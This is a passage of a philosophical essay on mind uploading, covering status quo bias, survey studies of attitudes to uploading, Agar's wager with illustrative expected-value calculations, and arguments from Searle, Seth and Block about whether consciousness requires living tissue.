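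Risk can also justify staying biological, but only when the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could list the dangers but could never have foreseen music or novels, which is a good reason not to consider only the downsides. But uploading has an unusually bad downside, because a society of unfeeling uploads might behave exactly as before, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

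Bostrom and Ord accept that natural selection has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. A similar argument for neurons is weaker, because evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness, and silicon was never an option. They also admit that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes and deals only with consequences. Leaving the biological brain is about as large a change as possible, and Habermas's objection to designing other people isn't mainly about consequences.

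Another defence is that preferring what exists can be rational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) considers theories on which a preference is irrational only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or wouldn't survive full information. He argues that these theories give no grounds for calling status quo bias irrational, because people often show it when they have all the relevant facts. He also considers theories on which the things themselves give us reasons. If Cohen is right about keeping valuable things, then losing something good is worse than failing to gain something equally good.

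Nebel's example is Job, whose family and wealth God allows Satan to destroy. God later gives Job twice as many animals and ten new children. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family, and nobody would accuse him of status quo bias. Similarly, an opponent of changing human intelligence can pass the reversal test by arguing that a change in either direction would destroy existing ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because other reasons may be stronger.

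*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, replies that this theory embodies the bias it is supposed to justify. This dismisses the theory too quickly. Nebel claims that some things are worth keeping for their own sake, not that something is good because it is the status quo, and his defence doesn't protect existing injustice or disease. His critics would have a stronger objection if they asked whether neurons are among the things worth keeping. A brain cell considered by itself seems more like a worn-out hip, which people replace without mourning, than like Job's children, who are obviously worth keeping for their own sake.

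Janhonen's short essay *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* offers a more modest defence, suggesting that our attachment to the familiar may have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true in situations like those our ancestors faced, but they never had to decide whether to move their minds into software.

### Who condemns uploading

Psychologists have studied why some people find uploading repugnant. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 participants. Each participant read a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one at a time and copy the neurons' functions to a computer or, in some versions used in one study, to another target. His body collapses and he wakes up in the new substrate. Participants then rated what he had done, mostly on seven-point scales, and the researchers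 tested which traits predicted the ratings.

The table lists how much approval rose or fell with each extra point on a trait, with the other traits in the model held constant. "Purity" means caring about chastity, decency and sanctity when judging right and wrong.

| Study | Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | −0.25 | not in the model | +0.10 |
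| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | −0.27 | not measured | +0.24 |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| Study 3 | 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

These effects are modest. Someone at the top of the purity scale would rate the scientist roughly one to one and a half points lower than someone at the bottom. The best models explained about a third of the variation in people's answers, and the model in Study 3 explained only 9 percent. Sensitivity to germs and disease made no difference. Religious people disapproved more in the American sample, but in Finland this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for moral values.

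In Study 1, Laakasuo and colleagues also varied whether the scientist's mind moved to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and the target made no significant difference to approval. This counts against the view that ordinary people are carbon chauvinists, because a chimpanzee is as biological as we are. People who condemned the scientist seem to have objected to moving a mind at all. With only about forty people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Study 2 found no significant difference between a scientist whose heart stopped and one whose heart kept beating.

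The paper also reports that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading. That result is doubtful because the methods section describes high scores on the suicide scale as approval of suicide, so the people more accepting of uploading may have been those who approve of suicide.

Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly found the link between sexual disgust and attitudes to mind upload but couldn't explain it. In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), he suggested that the link might even be reasonable, because digital people could reproduce by copying themselves, as an amoeba does by dividing, and sex would become obsolete.

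### The experience machine in reverse

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers conclude that people care about contact with reality, not only about how life feels. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling students they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave.

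According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, when De Brigard told the students nothing about their real lives, 54 percent wanted to return to reality. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, only 13 percent did. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, the students split evenly. If people mainly cared about contact with reality, far more of the students should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they already know, and *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that aversion to risk may also influence their choice.

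Critics point out that leaving the machine would also mean leaving everyone you know, which is a good reason to stay. Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo in a different way. He described a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked what would be best for Boris. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5 percent of 82 people chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than chose it in Nozick's original version. The study also suggests that the starting point matters a great deal, though it isn't a replication, because Weijers changed several things at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses an "expertise objection" to such surveys, that trained philosophers may judge thought experiments better than untrained people.

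De Brigard's study is the closest thing we have to evidence about whether people born on silicon would want to stay there, and it suggests that many would. But the study was about Nozick's experience machine, which changes whether a person's world is real. Someone uploaded into a robot body would be made of something different but could live on the same street as before.

### What debunking can show

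A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. If uploading disgusts someone because of how the human mating instinct works, she would feel the same disgust whether or not uploading was wrong, so her disgust is poor evidence that it is wrong. This is a problem for anyone whose only argument against uploading is that it disgusts them. Laakasuo and colleagues note that Kass openly appealed to disgust when he condemned such technologies.

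But the explanation doesn't show that uploading is harmless, since someone with a phobia of snakes may still be right that a particular snake is dangerous. The explanation also doesn't address arguments that don't depend on disgust, such as the claim that computers can't be conscious or Cohen's case for keeping valuable things.

The motives of uploading's supporters need explaining too. In Study 2, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, although the link weakened once the researchers included disgust. Laakasuo (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, also predicts approval. If disgust discredits the opponents, then fear of death and Machiavellianism should discredit the supporters, and both views have to be judged on their arguments.

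### Should the future be human?

Bostrom's 2005 article "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" answers writers, including Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who fear that technology will destroy human dignity. He separates the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade those who did it from the fear that posthumans would endanger everyone else. He points out that "dignity" can mean either the moral status that entitles someone to respect or a worthiness and nobility that some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why posthumans couldn't have both. A hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman because of our aeroplanes and long lives, but we haven't lost our moral status. Bostrom thinks that denying posthumans dignity while claiming it for ourselves is a double standard.

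Fukuyama fears that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, and that people who engineer themselves into something better will stop treating the rest as equals. Bostrom replies that societies have already extended equality to groups they once excluded, and could do so again. Neither can prove his prediction. Even if Fukuyama is right about the danger to ordinary humans, it doesn't follow that posthuman lives would be worth less.

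In the wider argument over whether the future should belong to humans, someone who shares Williams's loyalty or Nebel's conservatism can have good reasons to want there always to be humans. The claim that there should be only humans is much stronger. If digital people would function as we do and feel what we feel, their lives would be worth as much as ours, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle rules out treating them as lesser descendants because they run on chips.

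## The case for waiting while the answer is unknown

Someone may want to stay biological because she doesn't know whether an upload would feel anything, or whether it would be her, and a destructive scan can't be undone if she guesses wrong. She need not treasure flesh or be prejudiced against silicon. On this third view, staying biological is a sensible default until people know more. Anyone who holds this view should be ready to drop it if the evidence favours uploading, though a follower of Kass or Cohen need not be ready to drop theirs.

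The evidence so far settles very little. McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that agnosticism is the only justifiable stance on whether an AI could have experiences. He thinks both sympathisers and sceptics overestimate what the evidence shows. The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans towards biological naturalism, but he writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a definitive answer isn't currently possible. An upload would resemble a human brain far more closely than a chatbot does, which may make it more likely to be conscious. But the doubt about whether computation on chips can produce experience at all applies to both.

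### Agar's wager

Agar thinks some values belong to our species, but he also has an argument against uploading that doesn't depend on them. The argument is a wager, which he first set out in *Humanity's End* and restates in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011). The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to exchange their brains for faster electronic ones, while the philosopher John Searle argues that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Agar leaves this dispute open and asks what a person should do if she isn't sure who is right.

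| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thought |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with whatever enhancements leave your brain intact, but miss the bigger ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid being replaced |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live much longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You are dead, and a machine has replaced you |

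Agar models this on Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so the probabilities matter. He thinks someone who is 80 percent confident that Kurzweil is right should still refuse, because a 20 percent chance of death, or even a smaller one, is too much. That follows only if the loss in the right-hand column is large and the gain in the left-hand column is fairly small.

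Agar expects the loss to be large because he thinks medicine will probably defeat ageing before anyone can upload. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that new therapies will eventually add years to people's lives faster than the years pass, a point he calls longevity escape velocity. Agar claims only that uploading is harder than defeating ageing, not that de Grey is right about the date. Uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to turn all the relevant parts into computation. If ageing is defeated first, people who choose to upload will be giving up centuries of healthy biological life.

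Agar compares two lottery tickets to show that the gain is small. One offers a one-in-ten chance of $1 million, and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people live much longer, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Few of us have desires that only a vastly greater mind could satisfy. Someone with such a mind might not even care about her children, and Agar suspects most parents would find that as chilling as being unable to protect them.

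Danaher, writing for IEET, interprets the wager as being about scanning and copying, not gradual replacement, but Agar's article covers both. Agar would accept chips in peripheral parts of the mind, such as those that process vision, but he would stop well before electronics carried most of a person's thoughts.

The table leaves out the case where the upload is conscious but is a different person. The person who entered the scanner would be dead in that case too, so the wager is stronger than the table makes it look.

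### Humility about what a person is

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who calls herself a transhumanist, is more worried about the case that Agar's table omits. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells the calm of a Zen master and great mathematical ability, and it may soon sell "Merge", which moves all of a person's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Even if the procedure is medically safe, whether the customer survives it depends on what a person is, and philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries.

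Schneider recommends "metaphysical humility" because Merge might extend the customer's life or end it, depending on which theory of identity is true. Nobody should therefore accept a company's word that it can transfer a mind. Turner and Schneider want sellers to tell customers about the dispute, just as drug makers disclose medical risks. They provisionally prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace brain tissue.

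Waiting is the safer choice even though we don't know that uploading fails. A woman who keeps her brain working normally goes on existing on almost any theory that says there is a person to preserve, whereas Merge preserves her on only some of them. If there is no self, she has no survival to lose.

Humility is less helpful as an argument for *waiting*, because waiting only makes sense if people can learn something in the meantime. Schneider suspects that tests on patients with brain implants could eventually show whether chips support consciousness. She sees no similar test for identity, since a perfect copy would have the original's memories and believe itself to be the original. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, finds the cases for and against surviving an upload equally compelling and thinks the debate is stuck. If he is right, people who wait for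 proof that they would survive may never get it.

### What the critics say

In *Searle's Wager*, a reply to Agar, Neil Levy objects that a rule against doing anything that might entail death can't guide action, because it covers too many actions, including driving to work. He also thinks the risk from uploading is lower than Agar supposes.

Levy's first objection works against Agar's claim that a probability above zero "is all that the Wager requires". But Agar also says that a tiny probability might not be enough and that poor arguments for Searle's conclusion would weaken the wager. The better version compares expected payoffs, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) explains. Levy's objection doesn't defeat that version, but comparing payoffs requires numbers, and Agar gives very few.

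Mandik defends taking the risk. He calls people metaphysically daring if they accept a possible death for a benefit they couldn't otherwise get. He argues that people who believe they survive uploading will have a Darwinian advantage, whether or not they are right, because they will make backups and spread. This may correctly predict who will populate the future, but it is a poor reason for anyone to upload, because machines that felt nothing could spread just as well.

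The most important reply is that a dying person, such as someone with terminal cancer, has little or nothing to lose, so uploading could be rational for her even if it will probably fail. Agar accepts this reply and credits the philosopher Mark Walker with it. Schneider partly agrees. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan's interview with her for Scientific American, she says that if she had a month to live she might take a chance on brain chips. But she wouldn't expect to survive uploading, which she is convinced would only create a double.

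Agar treats the dying as a small exception because he expects medicine to have cured most fatal diseases by then. If it hasn't, the exception will eventually apply to nearly everyone.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody knows the real chances, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a woman thinks her upload has a 0.5 chance of being conscious, a 0.4 chance of being her if it is conscious, and a 0.7 chance of a good life if both are true. By her estimates, the chance that everything works is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, or about one in seven. Success would give her 400 good years as an upload, staying biological would give her 40, and any failure counts as zero.

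If she is risk-neutral and values every year equally, uploading is worth 0.14 × 400 = 56 years on average. That is more than 40, so she uploads. She would upload at any chance of success above 40/400 = 0.1.

But she may care less about her fourth century than about her next few decades. A simple way to model this is to let value grow with the square root of the number of years, so that four times as many years are worth twice as much. Then 400 years are worth 20, and 40 years are worth 6.3. Uploading is worth 0.14 × 20 = 2.8, which is less than 6.3, so she refuses. She would need a chance of success above 6.3/20, or about 0.32.

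| Years left | How she values years | Value of staying | Value of uploading | Chance of success needed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Equally | 40 | 56 | 0.1 | Upload |
| 40 | Square root | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.32 | Refuse |
| Half a year | Equally | 0.5 | 56 | 0.00125 | Upload |
| Half a year | Square root | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.035 | Upload |

The first two choosers agree about the science and the philosophy. They differ only in how much they want very long lives, and neither seems irrational. That difference no longer matters for someone with six months left to live.

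The same method casts doubt on Agar's claim about 20 percent. If the chance of success were 0.8, both healthy choosers would upload. A 20 percent doubt would keep the more cautious one biological only if she expected more than 256 years in her present body, because 0.8 × 20 is 16, the square root of 256. Unless she also thinks a radically enhanced life would be worth much less to her, Agar's conclusion depends heavily on his forecast about medicine.

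Counting failure as zero also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen, but an upload could suffer for centuries. A commenter in a LessWrong thread about Agar's article, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, repeats the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for what would feel like aeons.

In the example, the chance that the upload is conscious and is her, but that her life doesn't go well, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. Suppose such a life means 400 years of suffering, each as bad as a good year is good. The risk-neutral chooser must then subtract 24 from 56, which leaves 32, so she now refuses if she has 40 years left. Any chance of such a life above 4 percent would change her mind. The dying patient still uploads. But if each year of suffering is three times as bad as a good year is good, the expected value of uploading falls below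 zero under both rules, and even someone who will die tonight should refuse.

If the patient could reliably switch herself off, and so end a bad life after one year, she should upload after all. But she might not be able to rely on the switch, since someone who stole a copy of her would presumably disable it.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

If one woman uploads and the procedure fails, one person dies. Across a whole population the errors are correlated, so the risk isn't simply hers multiplied by the number of people.

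If a million people each have an unrelated operation with a 0.5 chance of success, about half of them will recover, and it is practically certain that some will. If a million people instead upload to the same kind of chip, with a 0.5 chance that such chips support consciousness, the expected number of conscious survivors is also half a million, leaving aside the other ways to fail. But there is a 0.5 chance that all million will be conscious and a 0.5 chance that none will.

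People might never discover the error. Agar points out that even if Searle were right, uploads would insist they were conscious, and would either be sincere or imitate sincerity perfectly. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a technologically advanced society with nobody there to enjoy it. Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, imagine that all humans upload and only other animals are left to feel grief or see the colours of a sunrise.

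Correlation matters even when the expected number of survivors is the same, because it affects whether anyone is left to recover from a mistake. A risk that is reasonable for a volunteer can therefore be unreasonable for humanity. If an operation kills half its patients, the others can see the deaths, stop the operation and raise children. But nobody could correct a mistaken transition that ended all human experience, and the loss would include all the conscious people who would have lived later.

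Keeping some people biological limits this loss. If uploads turned out to feel nothing but a tenth of humanity had stayed biological, those people could still have children and rebuild. But staying biological has its own dangers. Mandik retells part of a 1997 Greg Egan novel in which radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to reach Earth. Uploads offer the remaining biological humans a last chance to join them. The humans refuse because they don't believe they would survive the procedure, and the radiation kills them. A population with both kinds of people is less likely to lose everyone to either disaster.

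This arrangement may be hard to maintain. Agar sees little chance of a stable social compact between biological humans and uploads whose powers keep growing. If he is right, leaving a few people behind isn't much protection unless they also have land, resources and some way to defend themselves.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more. If we ignore the chance of prolonged suffering, the risk-neutral woman with 40 years left can expect 56 years by uploading now. She could instead wait ten years for research that will settle whether chips support consciousness. If they do, her chance of success rises to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and she can expect 112 years from uploading. If they don't, she keeps her remaining 30 years. Waiting therefore gives her an expected 10 + (0.5 × 112) + (0.5 × 30) = 81 years.

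She gains 25 years by waiting instead of uploading now. Ten of those are the years she spends waiting. The other 15 come from the research, which gives her an even chance of avoiding a mistake that would shorten her life by 30 years.

She could do better by living out her 40 years and uploading just before she dies, provided the scan would work equally well then. That plan is worth 40 + 56 = 96 years, even if she learns nothing in the meantime. The chooser who values years by their square root also prefers it to either uploading now or never uploading. So the disagreement between the two healthy choosers mostly disappears if uploading remains available later. Sudden death or dementia could ruin the plan, which gives people with early dementia a reason to upload sooner.

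Reversibility makes experiments less dangerous. Agar imagines surgeons who remove the parts of a brain that do arithmetic, preserve them perfectly and put in an implant. They can restore the tissue if something goes wrong, but only if someone notices the problem. The patient might be aware only of an answer, such as 25, and not of the multiplication that produced it, so she might report no change even if the implant had replaced some of her thinking. Agar compares gradual replacement to having Alzheimer's disease while using an electronic assistant so good that the patient never notices her losses. Schneider is more hopeful that such losses would show in what patients say and do.

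More intelligent advisers might not settle the matter either. Schneider and Mandik imagine superintelligent beings, once human, who tell unenhanced people that the mind-body problem has an obvious solution and beg them to upgrade. The unenhanced people can't understand the solution, and they can't tell whether this is because they are too limited or because the superintelligent beings have made an error. Upgrading to find out would mean taking the risk they are trying to assess.

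Roughly 60 million people die worldwide each year. If uploading existed and all of them could have it, a ten-year delay would deprive about 84 million people of a long and good life, at the example's success rate of 0.14. Those people would get almost none of the benefits of waiting, which would go to healthy people and later generations.

The fairest policy is probably to let dying volunteers go first, with protection against prolonged suffering, while healthy people wait. A small number of volunteers poses little risk to humanity. Their uploads could show whether memories and character survive the scan, and whether uploads are content or at least say they are. They would provide much weaker evidence about whether uploads are conscious, and almost none about whether they are the same people as the volunteers. Anyone who wants healthy people to keep waiting after that should say what further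 evidence would change their mind. If no evidence could, they are defending a permanent rule and need a reason other than uncertainty.

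## Arguments that consciousness needs living tissue

In the illustrative calculation, the woman gave her upload a 0.5 chance of being conscious. Some philosophers and neuroscientists would give an upload on an ordinary computer a much lower chance. Their reasons matter to her because one may rule out every machine, while another rules out only the computers that people build now.

### Simulation and causal powers

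Searle, whose doubts Agar used in his wager, published his best-known argument in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols he couldn't read. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese.

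An upload seems more promising than a rulebook for conversation because it reproduces what goes on inside a brain, but Searle thought this wouldn't produce understanding either. He imagined the man in the room opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, so that the water flows in the same pattern as the signals in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern but lack the brain's "causal powers", by which he meant its ability to produce mental states. Similarly, a perfect computer model of a stomach can't digest a pizza. Searle allowed that something other than neurons might have the brain's powers, but denied that a program could supply them.

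The best reply is that whether a simulation reproduces the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers, because simulating a computation carries it out. A good enough simulation of a brain is therefore conscious if consciousness is a computation, but not if consciousness is more like rain.

Ned Block, in a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, suggested that reasoning may be like adding, so that anything that does the computations is reasoning. He suggested that consciousness may instead be like freezing. A machine can carry out all the computations that describe water turning into ice without freezing anything. Carroll objected that a person inside a simulated storm would say she was getting wet, but the dispute is about whether she would feel wet.

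Comparisons can't settle this dispute, because each side picks one that already fits its view. Searle's side also has to explain what a simulated brain would lack. We know which powers a simulated stomach lacks because we know how acid and enzymes digest food, but Searle never identified the corresponding powers of the brain.

### Can a brain's activity be separated from the brain?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article that drew many replies, Seth begins by separating consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system does. Because humans have both, we tend to expect a clever machine to feel something. Seth thinks a sufficiently accurate imitation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence, but that the same doesn't follow for experience.

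Seth then questions computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. He uses Alan Turing's account of computation, in which a machine changes symbols one step at a time according to fixed rules. Engineers design ordinary computers so that the same program gives the same result on different chips. Seth doubts that brains have a program that can be separated from their physical material in this way. For example, neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same pulse both sends a signal and helps maintain the cell. Evolution has built new functions on top of many such dependencies, and Seth concludes that it may be impossible to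 separate what a brain does from what it is.

A functionalist can answer that an emulation could include the nitric oxide and the cellular housekeeping as extra variables. The emulation would then need more computation, and a scan that recorded only the wiring might miss something important, but neither problem shows that an upload couldn't be conscious. Seth would say that calculating how a gas spreads doesn't spread any gas. This is true, as is Searle's similar point about rainstorms, but it matters only if consciousness needs the gas itself and not just its effects on the signals.

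Seth also makes an argument about energy. Keeping software independent of hardware requires constant error correction, so that every 1 stays a 1, and this uses a lot of power. Brains use very little. He infers that if brains compute at all, they do what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which can't be separated from the particular hardware it runs on and dies with it. This seems a good argument that brains don't work like laptops, but a weaker one that a laptop couldn't do the same job using more energy. Seth accepts that a digital machine could simulate mortal computations, but points out that it would be doing different computations, which might not match them exactly.

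One of his own examples suggests that a function can depend on its material even in something that isn't alive. The researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design circuits on silicon chips. Some worked only at a certain room temperature, or depended on where the parts sat in relation to the power supply. Those circuits weren't alive, yet nobody could have copied them from a wiring diagram alone.

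Brains and computers also differ in how they depend on time. Only the order of steps matters in Turing's kind of computation, so an operator could stop an upload for a week between two steps and get the same result, whereas a patient would die if a surgeon stopped all the chemistry in their warm brain for an hour. Seth returned to this difference in "The Mythology of Conscious AI", a Noema magazine essay that won the 2025 Berggruen prize. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, quotes the essay on the contrast between biological and computational time, and on the energy needed to separate software from hardware.

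The usual reply is that a computer can divide time into steps so short that the errors are smaller than the random noise in real neurons. The emulation would still drift away from the original brain, but a small disturbance would also change the course of the original brain's activity. This reply addresses the worry about accuracy, but not the view that experience has to be a physical process that really flows and that a series of stored numbers can't be one.

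Data could help resolve part of this dispute. Seth and other researchers have developed ways to measure whether a system's large-scale activity predicts its own future as well as the fine detail does. Computers are designed so that it does. If this were also true of brains, it would be more plausible that an emulation could leave out the fine detail. Otherwise, a successful upload would need far more than a wiring diagram.

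### Prediction and staying alive

So far Seth has argued only that computation may not be enough. His argument that life matters starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. We experience the guess. The brain also makes guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to control it. If blood pressure is about to fall, preventing the fall matters more than representing it accurately. Seth thinks emotions reflect this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad, while a chair just appears to have a certain shape. He suggests that a formless feeling of being alive may lie beneath every other experience.

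Regulation also happens inside cells. Every living cell keeps rebuilding its own parts and the membrane around them, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars rather than its own parts, and a computer doesn't make its own parts either.

To connect self-production with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An organism survives only if it stays within a narrow range of conditions. Suppose its internal model gives a signal *s* the probability p(*s*). The signal's surprisal is −log p(*s*). In base 2, a signal that the model expects half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that it expects once in 1,024 times has a surprisal of 10 bits. An organism can't measure surprisal directly, but it can keep down a quantity called variational free energy:

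F = −log p(*s*) + D

D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of *s* is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal, and keeping F low keeps surprisal low. For example, a woman whose temperature falls to 35°C gets signals that are very improbable for a living human body. She shivers, which brings the signals back to normal.

Metabolism also involves free energy, in the older sense from physics of the energy in a system that can do work. Seth suggests that the two kinds of free-energy minimisation are in some physical sense the same. If they are, a single process runs from the chemistry of a cell up to conscious perception, and an engineer could not remove the biology at any level and still keep the mind.

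I find this the weakest step, because a weight on a spring and a current in a circuit can obey the same equation without being the same process. Seth says that researchers still debate what the equivalence means. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks that relying on predictive processing is probably a mistake. His earlier *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* grounds experience more directly in how living things use energy and in animal nervous systems.

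Seth also leaves open what a conscious organism needs besides being alive. Bacteria maintain themselves, but he doesn't claim that they are conscious. Suppose a conscious organism also needs to combine information about its body and its surroundings in a certain way. A functionalist will ask why that wouldn't be enough without metabolism. To answer, Seth needs evidence that metabolism contributes to experience itself, besides keeping the brain running.

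He mentions one possible source, the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, and so disturb electrical fields that experience depends on. But if Lane is right about anaesthetics, a functionalist would also expect the patient to lose consciousness, because neurons without energy stop signalling normally.

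### Seth's scenarios

Seth describes five ways artificial consciousness might or might not come about. He wrote about AI in general, but the last column applies each to an upload on an ordinary computer.

| What consciousness depends on | What a conscious machine would need | Ordinary upload |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that comes with intelligence | Enough intelligence | Conscious |
| Particular computations, such as sharing information across the whole system | A design that includes them | Conscious, if the emulation reproduces them |
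| Computations that only some materials can carry out | The right material | Doubtful, since it only approximates them |
| Functions that aren't computations, such as continuous electrical fields or exact timing | Hardware that physically has those functions | Probably not conscious |
| The living material itself | To be alive | Not conscious |

Seth leans towards the view that the living material itself matters, but admits that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, also finds the case inconclusive, but doesn't claim that AI is likely to be conscious or that computational functionalism is true. Seth doesn't seem to have changed his mind on the main point, since his reply to his commentators, listed on his *Research* page, is titled "The Stuff Matters".

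He also observes that every system we know to be conscious is alive. This is some evidence that consciousness requires life, but every such system is also an animal, descends from the same ancestor and depends on neurons. We can't learn which of these features matters by observing more animals.

### How special is life?

Even if Seth has picked the right properties, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of these properties are limited to living things only by accident. Researchers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems. Some new chips use continuous processes and fine timing, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. If self-maintenance helped organisms survive, it may be useful in machines too.

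Kleiner thinks this puts biological naturalists in a dilemma. If they choose a property that engineers can copy, they may soon have to call some machines alive. If they choose whatever engineers haven't copied yet, they will have to choose again after each new invention.

A biological naturalist could accept that some machines would be alive. Seth more or less does, since he says that a conscious machine would have to be alive but rejects the carbon chauvinism of requiring it to be made of carbon. His view would then rule out consciousness only in machines that aren't alive. Someone who wants human minds to stay in human tissue may therefore find much less support in it than they hoped for.

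Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism as the claim that no single kind of formal description both fits every organism that can feel pain and specifies when it is in pain. If this is true and engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, they couldn't make a system conscious by giving it the right organisation. But the definition doesn't mention biology, so it has the odd result that biological naturalism would be true if experience depended on souls that no mathematics could describe.

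Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that many close links between life and mind don't settle whether AI can be conscious. Consciousness might have evolved to keep bodies alive, but its original purpose doesn't determine what it can do now, just as feathers probably evolved before birds could fly. For Saad, the crucial claim is that having experiences requires having biological states, at least in our world. Seth's more cautious thesis, that we can understand human experience only in light of our being alive, is compatible with a conscious upload.

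A more radical view makes life necessary from the start. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine having only enough power for either an AI that begs to stay on or a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the AI. They hold that experience is a basic part of reality, and that a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. They also distinguish experience as how things feel from experience as undergoing the process of life. The second continues in dreamless sleep, and in this sense a patient under anaesthetic still experiences the loss of a toe.

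Bekkers and Ciaunica use "consciousness" in the second sense, so an upload that doesn't maintain itself lacks it by definition. This makes their conclusion too easy, because a woman deciding whether to upload wants to know whether her upload could have a toothache. They reply that if a machine had feelings without life, those feelings would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for them. But she would probably care more about whether the upload could feel pain than about what the feeling was called. Their condition also requires self-maintenance and metabolism rather than carbon as such.

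### Block's mechanisms

Block's hypothesis depends less on life. In a 2025 paper, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", he distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, since both break when you hit them, but glass breaks because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks. Functionalists think consciousness is like fragility, so anything with the right role has it. Block thinks it may also depend on the mechanism.

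Block's main candidate is the brain's combination of electrical and chemical signalling. He supports this with the example of comb jellies, which may have been the first animals to branch off from all the others. At one stage of life they have an almost purely electrical nervous system, while the animals people usually consider conscious, from insects to mammals, have electrochemical ones. He told Carroll that electrical systems seem to have been an evolutionary dead end, and called the idea "just a speculation".

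This evidence is rather thin. Comb jellies have survived for more than 500 million years, and biologists still disagree about which animals came first. More importantly, chemical signalling may have helped because it allows more flexible learning. If so, it helped animals compute better, as a functionalist would expect.

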